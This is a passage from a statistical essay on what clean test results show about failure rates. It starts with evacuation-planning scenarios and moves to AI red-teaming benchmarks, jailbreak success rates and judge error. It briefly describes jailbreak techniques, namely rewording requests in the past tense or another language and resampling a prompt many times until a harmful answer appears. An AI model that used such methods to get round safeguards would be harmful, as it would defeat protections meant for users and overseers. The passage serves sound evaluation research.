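Even a correlation as small as −0.04 means here that the 300 chosen conditions include none of the 500 bad ones. If the 300 were chosen at random, the chance of this would be about 1.6 in ten million. The correlation should be compared with those that random selection produces, which average zero. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) gives their typical size as on the order of one over the square root of the population size, which is 0.01 here. A person can reach −0.04 without bad intentions, by picking conditions that are easy to describe when the dangerous ones are hard to describe.

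By the same formula, the 300 scenarios are about as accurate as 19 random ones, since a random sample of that size typically has an error of five percentage points. The loss can be far greater in opinion polls. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) reports a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in survey data on the 2016 US election. Meng calculated that, with a correlation of that size, the answers of some 2.3 million people would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

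Such a small correlation can hide so many failures because the complete list is large. For a fixed number of chosen scenarios, a longer list makes f smaller and the square root in the formula larger. If the planners' 300 scenarios came from a million conditions instead of 10,000, a correlation of −0.004 would hide a 5% failure rate. Choosing more scenarios doesn't help if the selection keeps avoiding the same conditions. The planners could choose all 9,500 harmless conditions from the list of 10,000 and still see no failures, with a correlation of −1.

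The observed failure rate overestimates V only when Meng's ρ is positive. Planners often assume it is because they chose difficult cases on purpose, and sometimes they are right. If 60 of the 300 chosen scenarios had defeated the plan, the observed rate would be 20% and ρ about +0.12, so the planners would have overestimated V. But when no chosen scenario defeats the plan, either V is exactly 0 or ρ is negative. The scenarios may have been difficult in many ways, but if any failures exist, the selection missed them. The planners can't use "our cases were harder than average" as evidence for a low V without first showing that their idea of difficulty matches what actually defeats the plan.

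The evacuation planners can't estimate ρ and correct for it using only the scenarios they chose. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains that the sample contains only cases with R = 1, while the correlation also depends on cases with R = 0. Pollsters and health researchers can calculate it later, once an election or an official count has revealed the true average. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) did this for large surveys during the pandemic. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) calculates the correlation state by state for the 2024 US election, where values scattered around zero would indicate negligible bias. Evacuation planners have no comparable official result that reveals V, and they want to avoid learning it from real emergencies.

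### Questions to ask about a set of scenarios

The test results can't show how the scenarios were selected, so a reader has to ask. The reader can start by asking who chose the scenarios and whether the same people designed the plan. A designer who never thought of a blocked stairway will leave it out of both the plan and the test. It also matters whether the people choosing had seen any results, because a team that replaces awkward scenarios after a failed run makes ρ negative without intending to.

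A reader should next find out what list the scenarios came from, which survey statisticians call the sampling frame. It might be ten years of weather and traffic records, or a computer model that can generate any combination of conditions. If nobody can produce the list or the model, f is undefined and a failure rate doesn't refer to any population. If the list exists, the reader should check what it leaves out, since a condition that isn't on it can't be selected.

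The next thing to check is whether somebody else could follow the rule used to select the scenarios. They could follow "We took every fiftieth record from a random starting point", but "We took a representative range" leaves out how the choice was made. Matching a few averages doesn't fix this, as Gini and Galvani's 29 districts show. The rule should also cover removals as well as additions. Goerigk and colleagues drop combinations because the evacuation would take too long, which may be right for designing a timetable but would make a measured failure rate too low.

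Finally, a reader should check whether every condition on the list had a known, nonzero probability of being selected. The probabilities that von Schantz and colleagues attached to their scenarios are not selection probabilities. The i.i.d. formulas also require the selection probabilities to match P.

Many real sets contain some scenarios that were drawn at random and some that were not. Suppose a fixed plan passes 300 scenarios, of which a computer drew 59 at random from the right distribution and experts wrote the other 241. The 59 random scenarios support a bound of 5% on V at β = 5%. Counting all 300 as random would give a bound of 1%, but the planners have no basis for that figure.

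## Estimating what survives when the tests differ from real use

The planners who drew 299 days at random from summer records have a valid bound for summer but need one for the rest of the year. The corrections below apply only to random draws from the wrong distribution, so they can't help the planners who wrote their 299 days themselves. Those planners have no bound to correct, because β is a probability over random draws. Each correction turns a bound on $V_Q$, the violation probability under the sampling distribution Q, into a bound on $V_P$, the violation probability under the deployment distribution P. This requires a known limit on how far Q is from P.

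### When real cases are at most c times as likely

Suppose that no set of conditions is more than c times as likely in real use as in the draw, so that P(A) ≤ c Q(A) for every set A. The conditions that defeat the plan form one such set, so

$$V_P \le c\,V_Q .$$

The limit has to hold for every set of conditions because nobody knows beforehand which ones will make the plan fail. β stays the same because the scenarios are still drawn at random from Q.

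To get $V_P$ below ε, the planners need enough scenarios to get $V_Q$ below ε/c. For the town whose slow conditions make up 1% of future emergencies but only 0.1% of its records, c is 10 if the records are otherwise accurate. A 1% bound at β = 5% then takes 2,995 scenarios instead of 299.

*On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2024) reaches a similar result through rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. The method accepts a draw x from Q with probability P(x)/(c Q(x)). The accepted draws follow P, and on average one draw in c is accepted, so the user needs roughly c times as many scenarios. The proof uses rejection sampling only to count scenarios, so nobody has to carry it out, which would require knowing P. For the town, the paper's formula gives about 4,600 scenarios, which includes a margin in case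 fewer draws than average are accepted.

The direct inequality needs fewer scenarios here, and its proof is simpler. Madhusudanarao and Singh keep the draws that rejection sampling would discard and treat them as extra constraints. This is harmless in a theorem about every plan that passes the sample, but in the scenario approach it can change which plan is optimal, so the step needs more care.

They also show that when the planners have a short list of candidates for P, the best Q gives each condition a probability proportional to its highest probability under any candidate, and c is the sum of those highest probabilities. Suppose one forecast puts 70% of emergencies in summer and 30% in winter, another reverses the figures, and the two are identical within each season. Drawing half the scenarios from each season gives c = 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the planners need 418 scenarios for a 1% bound.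 If they sampled from one forecast and the other turned out to be right, c would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and they would need 698.

### When the probabilities differ by a limited amount

The total variation distance ρ between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set. Applying this to the conditions that defeat the plan gives

$$V_P \le V_Q + \rho .$$

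*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a neural network that decides when an optimisation program can stop searching. The network is calibrated on random problems so that at least 95% of new problems get a solution within 0.1% of the best possible. If the new problems come from a distribution at distance ρ from the calibration distribution, the guarantee falls to 95% minus ρ. This is because, for any given calibration set, the success rates under the two distributions differ by at most ρ, so their averages over all calibration sets also differ by at most ρ.

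For the town, ρ is 0.9 percentage points, the difference between 1% and 0.1%. The planners can use whichever correction gives the smaller bound without lowering the confidence level, because both follow from the same statement about $V_Q$.

| Random scenarios from the records | Bound on $V_Q$ (β = 5%) | Bound on $V_P$ from c = 10 | Bound on $V_P$ from ρ = 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% | 1.9% |
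| 2,995 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.91% |

Adding ρ raises the bound less than multiplying it by 10 does when there are few scenarios. As the number of scenarios grows, the multiplied bound keeps shrinking, but the bound with ρ added can never fall below 0.9%.

### When Q cannot produce some real cases

If part of real use lies outside what Q can produce, c is infinite and the ratio gives no bound. Suppose a company draws 299 prompts at random from the English conversations that people have with its AI model, and the model passes them all. Another 5% of real use is in other languages. Call this uncovered share π, and let $V_U$ be the violation probability within it. If the English part of real use matches Q, then

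$$V_P = (1-\pi)V_Q + \pi V_U \le (1-\pi)V_Q + \pi ,$$

because $V_U$ could be as high as 1. With $V_Q$ at most 1% and π = 5%, the bound is 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%. Simply adding π to the original bound gives 6%, which is close enough for most purposes.

Testing more English prompts can't bring the bound below 5%. The covered part also needs a correction if it doesn't match Q. For example, if some English prompts were up to twice as likely in real use as in the draw, the bound would be 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%.

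The company also has to know π, which it can't estimate from the test prompts. It can estimate π by drawing real conversations at random and checking whether Q could have produced each one. If it draws 59 and Q could have produced them all, π is at most 5% at β = 5%. The company would then be relying on two statements, each with a 5% chance of being false, so its overall confidence would fall to 90%. But if it can replay those 59 conversations, it would do better to test the model on them directly. If the model passes them all, $V_P$ is at most 5% at 95% confidence, without any assumption about Q. Checking coverage is more useful when the records show what kind of case occurred but lack the detail needed to run it again.

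### When every real case is slightly different

Suppose a traffic simulator rounds every travel time to a whole minute. Real travel times almost never fall on a whole minute, so the simulator can produce almost none of the real cases. Then π and ρ are practically 1 and c is infinite, even though rounding changes each time by at most half a minute. A useful correction for this mismatch has to measure how far the simulated cases are from the real ones.

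Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use the Wasserstein distance. Imagine pairing every sampled case δ with a real case δ′, in such a way that the sampled cases follow Q and the real ones follow P. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance within pairs that any such pairing can achieve:

$$W(Q,P) = \inf\, \mathbb{E}\,[d(\delta,\delta')] .$$

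The user chooses the measure of distance d and must know a number μ that W(Q, P) doesn't exceed. The user also chooses a radius R and asks how often, under Q, a case has some failing case within distance R. Campi and colleagues call this probability the adversarial risk, because an adversary who could shift each case by up to R would cause a failure that often. Their Theorem 5 states that, with confidence 1 − β,

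$$V_P \le \bar\varepsilon(k_R) + \frac{\mu}{R} .$$

Here $k_R$ counts the sampled scenarios that either have a failing case within distance R or hold the solution in place, and $\bar\varepsilon(k_R)$ is an upper bound on the adversarial risk. To compute this bound, the analyst halves β in the equation for observed complexity, then adds a second sum to the side with β. The second sum has the same terms as the first, but i runs from N + 1 to 4N and the sum is multiplied by β/(6N). For k below N, the new equation has two solutions, and the smaller one, t, gives $\bar\varepsilon(k) = 1-t$. If k = N, the bound is 1.

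The term μ/R comes from Markov's inequality. If the average distance within pairs is at most μ, no more than a fraction μ/R of the pairs can be further apart than R, since otherwise they alone would push the average above μ. (If no pairing reaches the smallest average, some come arbitrarily close to it, and the conclusion is the same.) If the plan fails in a real case δ′, either its partner δ lies within R, so δ has a failing case nearby and counts towards the adversarial risk, or the two are further apart than R, which happens with probability at most μ/R. Adding the two probabilities gives $V_P$ ≤ adversarial risk + μ/R, and the scenarios provide the bound on the adversarial risk.

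Suppose the planners set the clearance time by drawing 299 simulated days, taking the slowest evacuation time, and adding a safety margin of R hours. A real day can exceed this time only if its simulated partner was slower than all 299 sampled days, or if the evacuation times of the real day and its partner differ by more than R. The first has probability at most 1% at β = 5%. If the simulator is wrong by six minutes on average, the second has probability at most 10% with a one-hour margin, for a total of at most 11%. A three-hour margin reduces the total to 4.3%. Markov's inequality allows for the worst case, in which most days are accurate and a few are badly wrong, so planners who knew more about the errors could use a smaller margin.

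When the plan stays fixed, increasing R makes μ/R smaller but puts more failing cases within distance R of each scenario, which raises $k_R$. Campi and colleagues suggest trying several radii and using the best. Trying h of them raises the chance of a false guarantee from β to at most hβ. Offsetting this increase loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on β only through its logarithm.

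In their numerical example, they draw 500 points uniformly from a disk of radius 1 and find the smallest convex shape that contains them. A new point fails if it falls outside the shape. They set μ = 0.001 and try 30 values of the radius R at a total confidence of 99.9%. The best value is R = 0.023, where μ/R contributes 4.3 percentage points to a bound of 20.9%.

They then look for distributions within the allowed distance that raise the failure rate as much as possible. Moving the probability near the disk's edge out to the edge produces a failure rate of 7.2%. Moving only the probability just inside the shape to just outside it produces 11.8%, so the bound is less than twice an achievable failure rate. In a second experiment, with 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the bound is 6.6% and the higher of the two rates is 3.7%. The more damaging change uses knowledge of the finished shape. The theorem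 allows this, so it also covers attackers who respond to the system, as long as the new distribution stays within μ.

Campi and colleagues also test their bounds on adversarial risk with data from 16 flights of a small remotely piloted NASA aircraft. They use 1,350 random points from 12 flights to fit a band that should contain the lift coefficient. The band misses 1.36% of other points from those flights and 1.92% of points from the remaining four. Both rates are below the ordinary bound of 3.17%, but the theory doesn't guarantee this for the new flights. Allowing for the deviations usually seen between flights raises the bound to 12%. When they design the band to withstand such deviations, it is 18% wider, that bound falls to 2.93%, and the band misses 0.34% of points from the new flights. The size of these deviations came from separate studies of the aircraft, and a planner without such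 studies would have to guess it.

The same problem arises with μ, which can't be determined from the scenarios drawn from Q. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026), the failure rates under a shifted distribution stayed below the μ/R bound for every shape tested. But Pantazis and Chong had specified both distributions, so they could calculate a valid μ. They warn that μ/R can become large when the distributions differ substantially. In the disk example, a μ ten times larger would add 43 percentage points to the bound at the same radius. The theorem also requires i.i.d. scenarios from Q, so it doesn't cover a handwritten list, even if μ is small.

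### Whether hard test cases make a pass conservative

People who choose difficult scenarios often argue that a plan that passes the test should do even better in real use, because real use will be easier. The ratio c shows when this is true. Suppose winter nights make up 10% of real emergencies, but the planners make them 50% of a random draw because they expect trouble then. Winter nights are 0.2 times as likely in real use as in the draw. All other conditions make up 90% of real emergencies but only 50% of the draw, so they are 1.8 times as likely in real use.

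After 299 clean scenarios, $V_Q$ is at most 1%. If the planners can show that the plan fails only on winter nights, $V_P$ is at most 0.2%, and the test was conservative. If the plan could fail at any time, they can claim only that $V_P$ is at most 1.8%, which is weaker than the 1% bound they would have had by sampling from P. Taken over all conditions, c can never be less than 1, because the probabilities under P and Q both add up to 1 and drawing more of some cases means drawing fewer of others. The argument therefore depends on already knowing where the failures are, and the test is usually meant to find that out.

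Now suppose the planners forgot chemical fires that close the main road, which account for 5% of real emergencies. Even if all other failures happen on winter nights, the bound is 0.95 × 0.2% + 5% = 5.19%. Tests drawn to match the other 95% of emergencies exactly would have given 5.95%. The harder tests therefore lower the bound by about three quarters of a percentage point, while the omitted fires still add five points. Making the winter nights even harder would not reduce those five points.

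A better version of the argument works for plans that depend on a single measure of difficulty. A clearance time fails only when the town needs more hours than it allows. If, for every t, real days require more than t hours no more often than sampled days do, then $V_P$ can't exceed $V_Q$, and the planners don't need to know which conditions cause the delays. The ten-road plan has no such measure, because a day that is easy for one road may be hard for another.

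A version of this reasoning works even for a hand-picked list. Suppose the plan passes on a winter night with the town full and the bridge closed, and that making conditions easier can never turn a pass into a failure. If 97% of real emergencies are no harder than this in any respect, the plan will pass in all of them, so $V_P$ is at most 3%. This bound needs no random draw of scenarios and no β, but it does need good grounds for the 97%. The assumption about easier conditions can also fail, because a plan can suit slow walkers and still delay fast ones, as in the terminal that von Schantz and colleagues simulated.

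### When scenarios depend on one another

Random draws can come from the right distribution and still depend on one another, as consecutive days of weather do. Suppose 1% of days are slow, but they come in spells that last five days on average, and after an ordinary day the chance that a new spell begins is always the same. For slow days to make up 1% of the total, that chance must be about 0.2%. The probability that N consecutive days include no slow day is then

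$$0.99 \times (1-0.00202)^{N-1} .$$

For 299 days this is 54%, whereas independent draws would give 5%. To get it down to 5%, the planners need 1,478 consecutive days, about five times as many.

Much of the theory for dependent data assumes mixing, which means that the influence of one observation on later ones fades with time. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes Yu's 1994 method, which divides the sequence into nearly independent blocks and uses the number of blocks as the sample size. For a Markov chain, where tomorrow depends only on today, the influence shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. In the example, that factor is about 0.8, so the influence halves about every three days. According to *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, matching the error bound for independent data this way multiplies the number of observations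 needed by the mixing time, which is a large increase when the influence fades slowly.

The planners could apply the idea by keeping only one day in thirty. If b(k) measures how much dependence remains after k days, the probability of any event in a sample of m days spaced k apart differs from its i.i.d. value by at most (m − 1) b(k). The scenario bound then holds for the kept days, with that amount added to β. In the example, 299 days spaced this way bring the chance of missing every slow day back to 5.0%, but collecting them takes more than 24 years. The planners also have to know b(k), and Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, notes that such coefficients are hard to estimate in practice. Spacing may not help at all with a list that one team wrote in one week, because the same people's assumptions affect every scenario.

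The binomial bound for convex problems doesn't directly apply to the full, dependent sample. It sums binomial probabilities, which describe a count of independent draws, and that count has a different distribution when the draws are dependent. The complexity-based bounds also rely on independence. Campi and colleagues remove one scenario, solve the problem with the others, and treat the result as fixed while the removed scenario varies. They can do this only because the others carry no information about it.

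Near-copies can make the observed complexity too low. The 12 random days support only a 22% bound, but if the planners enter each one 25 times, the bound appears much tighter. The slowest day determines T, and removing one copy of it leaves 24 others, so removing scenarios one at a time never changes T. With k = 0 and N = 300, the observed-complexity equation gives a bound of about 1.5% at β = 5%. An analyst therefore has to check for copies before counting.

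Lauer argues that another family of bounds holds unchanged when the samples are dependent. These bounds use the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of passes and failures a set of possible decisions can produce. As stated, the claim can't hold for every dependent sequence. If the sample is 100,000 copies of one random day and T is the time that day needs, Lauer's formula would bound V at about 3.7% with 95% confidence. But T depends on a single draw, so if evacuation times vary continuously, V exceeds 3.7% with probability 96%. The proof requires that swapping individual observations with independent copies leave the joint distribution unchanged, and here it doesn't.

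A simpler remedy is to group dependent cases into one larger scenario. Pantazis and Chong treat the whole path of a moving system as one scenario, and a path fails if the system leaves the predicted region at any step. The steps can depend on one another as long as the paths are independent. Similarly, the planners with 12 days and 25 variants of each could count each day as one scenario that fails if any variant fails.

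This remedy can require a lot of data. In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) plan how a car park can store energy in parked electric vehicles. Each scenario is one day's departures and battery limits. They consider independence reasonable because departures on one day are barely correlated with those on the same weekday in later weeks. They count two variables per time step in their bound, so an hourly plan for one day has 48. With ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula of Alamo and colleagues requires about 1,900 scenarios. That is five years of daily records, or 37 years if the car park uses only one weekday's records, and drivers' habits would probably change in that time.

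## Working out what a clean red-team result shows about an AI model

When Anthropic describes one of its AI models as safer than the previous one, it means that the new model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). An eval, short for evaluation, is a set of test inputs with a rule for judging the responses. Like the office planners' twelve passes, a perfect score on hand-written inputs doesn't bound the failure rate in real use. Developers still rely on such scores when deciding whether to release a model. To see how much a clean result shows, we can calculate what it would show if the inputs were random, then look at how real test suites differ from random samples.

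### Fitting the terms to an AI model

In red-teaming, a scenario is a prompt, or a task if the system is an autonomous agent. The model, with its settings and safeguards, takes the place of the finished plan. A violation is a response or action that a judge counts as harmful. Since the model is fixed before testing begins, the simple formula for a fixed plan applies.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. The formula still applies if V is the probability of a harmful answer when a tester draws a prompt at random from P and the model answers it once. V then averages over both the prompts and the model's random choices.

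P is harder to specify. It includes ordinary questions, requests from people who want to do harm, and deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack. A company that draws 299 conversations at random from real use and finds no violation can bound V at 1%. But there is a 74% chance that its sample contained no attacks, and a model that failed on every attack and on nothing else would have a V of only 0.1%.

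If the company instead drew 299 attacks at random from all real attacks and the model resisted them all, the violation probability among attacks would be at most 1%, but the test would not cover ordinary use. Red teams mostly want to know about attacks, so they should state their result per attack. A reader who takes it as a rate per conversation will overestimate or underestimate how often the model fails.

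### How people put test suites together

Kaur (2026) audits eight widely used suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The two most cited adversarial ones are AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and HarmBench, with 400. Kaur describes such suites as curated and notes that benchmark prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. Prompts written this way have no known probability of selection, so AdvBench and HarmBench are hand-picked in the sense used here.

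Some suites in the audit don't test for harmful answers. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, so a perfect score on those prompts is no evidence that the model resists attacks. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and a model can choose the right answer and still behave badly.

The SafetyBench subset that Kaur counts has 2,100 questions in Chinese. Its makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords, because commercial services would have filtered them, and then kept 300 questions in each of seven categories. A reader should look for removal rules like this in any set of scenarios. The questions that trip a filter may well be the ones a model is most likely to get wrong, and a high score on the rest doesn't show how the model would do on them.

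Quotas are another common method of choosing scenarios. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote for a large comparison of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The prompts cover 16 kinds of forbidden use taken from major AI companies' usage policies, with ten prompts for each. Each kind therefore makes up 6.25% of the set, however common it is among real attacks.

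Even if the ten prompts in each category were a random sample of real attacks of that kind, ten clean results would show only that the violation probability in that category is at most 26%. All 160 clean results together would bound the average across categories at 1.9%, but that average weights every category equally. If one category made up half of all real attacks, it would be eight times as common in use as in the suite, and the bound for real attacks would rise to about 15%.

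The prompts may also be poor examples of their category. Chouldechova and her co-authors checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that one clearly asked for a violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. If the judge applies the policy correctly, a model cannot fail on the harmless prompts, so they add to the number of tests without testing anything. If the judge instead counts every compliant answer as a successful attack, those prompts make the model look worse than it is. Chu and colleagues reported that 31% to 52% of their 160 prompts succeeded without a jailbreak, depending on the model, which probably reflects the prompts as much as the models.

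### What zero harms in 520 prompts would show

If AdvBench's 520 prompts were independent random draws from real attacks, and a model gave no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its violation probability would be 0.57% at β = 5%, or about one in 174. Kaur calculates this with the exact form of the rule of three. For 2,100 clean prompts, the bound would be 0.14%, or one in 701.

Kaur also asks the reverse question: how often would a model with a given harm rate produce a clean result? She calls this the false-certification probability. For a harm rate $p$ and $n$ independent prompts, it is $(1-p)^n$, the same expression that gave the chance of missing every slow evacuation day.

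| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred will almost certainly fail at least once in 520 prompts. A model that gives one harmful answer in a thousand will pass all 520 more often than not. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying that second model below 5%, a tester needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has. For a failure rate of one in a hundred thousand, the tester needs 299,572.

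The 59.4% in the table is the chance that a model passes if its harm rate is 0.1%. The chance that a model which passed has that harm rate is a different number, because it also depends on how common models with that rate are.

Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for harms that occur about once in a hundred prompts but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The claim about rare harms is well supported, because departures from random sampling give no reason to expect a small suite to find rare failures. The claim about more common harms holds only if the prompts are close to independent draws from the right distribution. Kaur states both conditions, and most of the difficulty is in meeting them.

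Showing that a model is safer than its predecessor takes even more prompts, because it means comparing two uncertain rates. Suppose the old model's harm rate was 1% and the new one's is 0.5%. In Kaur's simulations, a test the size of AdvBench would detect this improvement only 22.6% of the time, and one the size of HarmBench 18.7% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, with a 5% chance of announcing an improvement when there is none. So a developer could see no harmful responses on 520 prompts, which would give a respectable bound on the harm rate if the prompts were random, and still be unable to say that the new model is safer than the old one.

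### When prompts resemble one another

Prompts written from the same template are like the planners' 25 variants of a single day. A model that refuses one phrasing tends to refuse its paraphrases, so the tenth paraphrase adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If prompts come in families of m, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same family, then

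$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\,r, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent prompts that would estimate the average harm rate as well as the actual prompts do. With families of ten prompts and a within-family correlation of r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample size is less than a third of 520.

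It is tempting to put 274 into the formula for a clean result, which gives a bound of 1.1%. Kaur warns against this. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, while a clean-result bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, and the two don't change by the same factor. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and prompts within a family fail independently at that rate. If the average harm rate is V, the probability that a family of m prompts produces no harm is

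$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{(1-r)\,V}{1-r+j\,r}\right).$$

When r = 0, every factor is 1 − V, so the family counts as m independent prompts. As r approaches 1, every factor after the first approaches 1, and the family counts as a single prompt. The bound is the value of V at which the product, raised to the power of the number of families, equals β. For 520 clean prompts and β = 5%, this gives the following bounds.

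| Correlation within families | Bound with 52 families of 10 | Bound with 20 families of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 14% |

For families of ten and r = 0.1, the beta-binomial bound of 0.82% is tighter than the shortcut's 1.1%. But the tester has to know r, and a clean result can't supply it because data without failures contain no evidence on whether failures cluster. The tester could take r from an older model that did fail on the same prompts and assume that the new model behaves similarly. Without such evidence, only the last row doesn't depend on a guess about r, and it still assumes that the families were sampled at random.

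### Counting responses, prompts or campaigns

The opposite arrangement, several responses to each prompt, causes a similar problem. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On 328 held-out prompts, Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

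However, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that are harmful. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, but if each of the four prompts led to one to five of them, the share was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Dividing four by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses and give the lowest figure in that range.

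With human red teams, a single trial can be much larger. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the prompts are neither independent nor identically distributed. A second trial would require starting again with a different person, or at least with no memory of the first attempt. Five such campaigns, all unsuccessful, give an upper bound of 45% on the share of campaigns that would succeed, and only if the five are drawn at random from the campaigns of interest. Counting the 500 prompts as independent trials would give a bound of 0.6%.

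The experts may well have learned more about the model in those five campaigns than 500 canned prompts could reveal. The 45% doesn't reflect their skill because it is calculated without knowing how often such a campaign succeeds against a model with a serious weakness. If there were good evidence that this kind of campaign nearly always breaks weak models, five failed attempts to break this one would be strong grounds for confidence in it, but because of that evidence rather than the number of attempts.

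### How far benchmark prompts are from real use

Enough independent prompts would give a good bound under Q, but the company needs one under P. Kaur compares AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measures similarity in two ways. One is based on the words two texts share, with more weight given to rare words. The other uses a neural network to represent each text as a point, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

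On average, prompts within the benchmarks are 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as they are to the real queries. Measured by shared words, the average similarity is 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Measured by meaning, the averages are 0.19 and 0.055.

The ratio is unsurprising, because any set of prompts about a single subject would probably show a similar pattern. Kaur also reports distances between whole collections, which are harder to interpret. The two benchmarks are 0.014 to 0.022 from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. She takes this to mean that the benchmarks don't converge on a common picture of deployment. But on this scale, a benchmark is also no further from ordinary use than from another benchmark, so the ratio is better evidence of separation.

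LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, which is only one part of P. A red-team suite is meant to resemble real attacks, and it could do so closely while being far from everyday conversation. Kaur says explicitly that her measurements don't bound the distance to attack traffic, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure it. She thinks building one should take priority over making the benchmarks bigger. That seems right, since more prompts from the wrong distribution improve only the bound for that distribution.

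The company also cannot use such a distance as the μ in the Wasserstein bound of Campi and colleagues, because μ must be an upper limit on the full Wasserstein distance. One of Kaur's measures, the sliced Wasserstein distance, averages the distances between the two collections after projecting both onto single lines. Projection never increases the distance between collections, so this average is never larger than the full Wasserstein distance and can be smaller.

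More fundamentally, a small distance in wording may not mean a small difference in risk, because a model may refuse particular formulations of a harm without avoiding that harm in general, a distinction Kaur draws. Published attacks have turned refusals into compliance by putting a request into the past tense or another language, which barely changes the subject of the prompt. If the suite has only the plain wording and real attackers use the others, then π (the share of real cases that the suite cannot produce, from the previous section) may be close to 1.

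### What a success rate estimates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the fraction of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. A clean result is a rate of zero. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this rate has a definite meaning only when the tester has specified a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, a probability distribution over attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, such as how many tries they get. The rate then estimates a probability, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival in a wider group of patients. Without the goal distribution, the rate describes only the prompts in the suite.

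Their main example concerns the number of tries. Huang and colleagues had compared two jailbreak methods on a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and reported success rates of 89% for their own and 31% for the established one. For the established method they generated one response to each prompt. For their own they generated 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. If a single response to some prompt is harmful with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

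$$1-0.99^{392} \approx 98\%.$$

The 89% and the 31% measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method is better. Chouldechova and her co-authors repeated the experiment with 49 responses under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. The rate for at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. In another test, they sent 160 plain prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

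The average success rate on a single try doesn't determine the success rate over many tries. Suppose two hypothetical models both give a harmful answer in 1% of single tries. The first has a 1% chance of doing so on each try, whatever the prompt. The second always answers one prompt in a hundred harmfully and never does so for the rest. After 392 tries per prompt, about 98% of prompts will have produced a harmful answer at least once from the first model, but still only 1% from the second.

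Red teams often test each prompt once, while a determined attacker can retry the same prompt many times. If 520 random prompts with one response each are clean, the average harm rate per try is at most 0.57%. For a given average, the chance of at least one harmful response over repeated tries is highest when every prompt has the same chance of success, because retrying a prompt that always succeeds adds nothing. A rate of 0.57% per try then becomes 5.6% over ten tries and 90% over 392. A tester who worries about persistent attackers should therefore give each prompt as many tries as an attacker would have, and count the prompt as one trial that fails if any response is harmful.

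The judge's mistakes enter the result too. If a judge recognises a fraction TPR of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the others, the success rate to expect is

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha),$$

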